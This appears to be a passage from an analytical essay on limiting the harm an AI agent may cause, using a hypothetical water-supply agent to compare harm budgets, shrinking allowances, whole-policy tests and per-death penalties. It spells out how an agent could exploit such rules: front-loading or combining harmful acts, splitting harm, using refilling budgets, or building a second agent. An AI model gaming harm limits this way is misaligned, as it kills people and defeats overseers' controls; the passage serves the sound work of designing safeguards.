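The square root can still help with uncertainty about the total. Suppose each of 300 decisions kills between 0 and 80 people, with an average of 40, and the outcomes are independent. The worst case is 24,000 deaths, but under a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) the chance of more than about 15,650 is below one in a million. The expected total of 12,000 grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and only the margin above it grows with the square root. If every decision relies on the same mistaken forecast, the outcomes are not independent and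 the bound does not apply.

Privacy also provides a real case of budgets that refill. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, analysed the code and settings Apple used to collect emojis, new words and other data from consenting users. Each item had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, within the range common in research. But across the four types of data Apple first announced, the system allowed a total loss of up to 16, renewed every day with no lifetime limit. Over a year, the permitted loss added up to 5,840.

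The water agent could exploit the same arrangement if its budget of 9,999 deaths refilled every year. Its 480 deaths a year would never come close to the limit, and an agent that used the full budget every year could kill 249,975 people in 25 years. Tang and colleagues ask for meaningful limits on both the daily loss and the loss over a device's lifetime.

### Allowances that shrink

A designer who can't measure past harm can use shrinking allowances instead. If the first is θ/2 and each later one is half the one before, the total after n acts is at most

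θ × (1 − (1/2)ⁿ)

which is always below θ. The examiner needs only the number of acts so far and an upper limit on the harm of the next one. The same method works for risk, with allowances of ε/2, ε/4 and so on.

The water agent's seventh allowance is 78 deaths and its eighth is 39, so its first seven decisions pass and the eighth does not. It has to stop after seven months and 280 deaths, which is 9,720 below the threshold. From the fourteenth act on, its allowance is less than one death.

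Allowances that shrink more slowly postpone this. The series θ/2, θ/6, θ/12 and so on, where the kth allowance is θ/(k(k + 1)), also adds up to less than θ. It lets fifteen decisions through, and its allowances don't fall below one death until the hundredth act. But no series can avoid it, because endless allowances can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. Some allowances shrink towards zero and still add up to more than θ. Dividing 5,000 by the number of the act gives 5,000, 2,500, 1,667 and 1,250, which already total more than 10,000.

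An agent that gains from harm would cause the most harm at the start. By using each allowance in full, it could kill 9,995 people in thirteen acts. It would also benefit from combining acts, whereas under a fixed limit per act it would benefit from dividing them. The water agent could combine 125 of its decisions into a first act that kills 5,000 people. Carrying unused allowances forward would remove this incentive, but the examiner would again have to measure past harm, as with an ordinary budget.

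### Judging the whole policy

A whole-policy criterion evaluates all the consequences of an agent's policy together. An examiner who applies it to the water agent before deployment will predict 12,000 deaths, so the agent will fail.

The whole-policy criterion also counts harms that a budget can miss, such as the deaths from the poisoned lake when an examiner has tested each discharge only in clean water. An agent cannot evade the criterion by building a second agent to do the killing, because the second agent's victims are among the people the policy kills.

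The criterion has to hold in every situation. Otherwise, a policy that kills nine million people if a drought occurs would pass a 1% risk limit when the chance of drought is 1 in 1,000. The examiner must therefore also test the situation in which the drought has begun and mass harm is certain.

Requiring every run to stay within a limit can be too strict if the limit counts harm that the agent can't prevent. In Haviv's case, no policy keeps every run within 12.5%, because half the runs lead to the part of the system with 20%, whatever the agent does.

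The main weakness is that somebody has to predict everything the agent will do and the consequences. Even if the water agent had only two options each month, it could make 2³⁰⁰ different sequences of decisions in 25 years, a number with 91 digits. Jilk's proof rules out a general procedure for answering such questions, so an examiner has to rely on samples, on approximations or on an agent simple enough to analyse.

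Whether a policy passes can also depend on whether forecasting errors are correlated. Suppose a more careful policy is expected to kill 32 people a month, or 9,600 in total. If each monthly forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 deaths, the chance of reaching 10,000 is about 0.2%. If one mistaken assumption shifts every forecast by the same percentage, with a standard deviation of 25%, the chance is about 43%. With a risk limit of 1%, the policy passes in the first case and fails in the second, though the central forecast is the same.

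Over a long enough period, almost every useful service would fail the test, including the hospital program. Ending the evaluation after 25 years avoids this but ignores later deaths. If the company updates the agent during those years, the new policy needs a new test, which has to start from the deaths already on record.

The rule with a reserve is an easier compromise. Before each act, the examiner adds up the harm so far, the harm the act would do and the least harm that any acceptable continuation would do. This requires finding one good way to continue, which is usually much simpler than predicting what the agent will do. But the rule keeps the total down only if somebody repeats the check before every act and can enforce the result.

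### A price on every death

One can also drop the threshold and subtract a penalty for harm, as research on side effects does. The agent then maximises

gain − w × H

where w is the price of one death. Suppose each decision about the water supply saves $50 million. At a price of $5 million per death, 40 deaths cost $200 million, so the agent rejects the first decision and kills nobody. Dividing the harm doesn't help it, since 40 deaths cost the same in one act or in forty, and a new copy pays the same price as the old one.

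The two sides balance when w is $1.25 million per death. At $1.26 million the agent rejects all 300 decisions, and at $1.24 million it makes them all and kills 12,000 people. Naiff and Goel describe the usual advice, which is to start with a very high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its task. This assumes that some range of weights makes the agent both useful and safe, and that people will notice when they have left that range. People may not notice, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that nobody else does.

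A constant price per death also permits any number of deaths if the gain is large enough. At $5 million per death, killing 10,000 people costs $50 billion, so a plan that kills them and gains $60 billion is allowed.

A penalty that rises with harm gives more protection, but it must rise with the running total, not with the size of each act. If the penalty for each act were the square of the number of deaths it caused, one act with 10,000 deaths would incur a penalty of 100 million, while 250 acts with 40 deaths each would incur only 400,000 in total, so the agent would again gain by dividing the harm.

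Yu and colleagues use a penalty that avoids this. Their agent keeps a running total z of how far it has exceeded a limit, and each act costs it the resulting change in

- Φ(z) = 0 if z is zero or less,
- Φ(z) = Λz² ÷ (2W) if z is between 0 and W,
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z is above W.

The penalty for one more unit of harm rises steadily from 0 to Λ as the running total grows, then stays at Λ. When the agent adds up the penalties for all its acts, the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum depends only on the final total of harm. Dividing an act into smaller ones therefore doesn't change the total penalty.

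Suppose z counts the deaths the water agent causes, Λ is $5 million and W is 10,000. The agent keeps making decisions that save $50 million each until the price reaches $1.25 million per death, at about 2,500 deaths, and then stops. If each decision saved $250 million, or $6.25 million per death, it would never stop, because the price can't rise above $5 million. Yu and colleagues cap the price because an unlimited penalty would weaken their guarantees about how fast the agent learns.

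Those guarantees also show that such a method is far from a ban. The accumulated excess over the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. That is good enough for a radio transmitter that has to limit its delays, but the total may keep growing without end and can still reach 10,000 deaths. The running total can also go below zero, so an agent that has done better than the limit for years may later do worse for a while without any penalty.

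In practice, even a strict ban may be implemented as a finite penalty. Sootla and colleagues define the penalty for exceeding the budget as infinite, but they train their agents with a large finite one. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget. At 10,000 and 100,000, some runs went over budget again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

A price per death and a harm budget can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, though neither helps with deaths that nobody records. At $5 million per death, the price stops the water agent from using up its harm budget on decisions that save $50 million each. If each decision saved $250 million, the price would allow it, but the budget would still stop the agent after 249 decisions.

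### When no single agent exceeds its budget

Suppose 300 water companies each use an agent from a different developer, and each agent makes one decision that kills 40 people. Together they kill 12,000 people, but each agent has used only 0.4% of a budget of 9,999 deaths. Testing each agent's whole policy doesn't help, since every policy passes on its own. A high enough penalty would discourage all 300 decisions, but it would not limit the total. A regulator could set one budget for the whole industry, but would then have to decide which companies may use it.

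Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), calls a risk "accumulative" when many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until it cannot withstand a further shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over more human roles, even if no single system seizes power.
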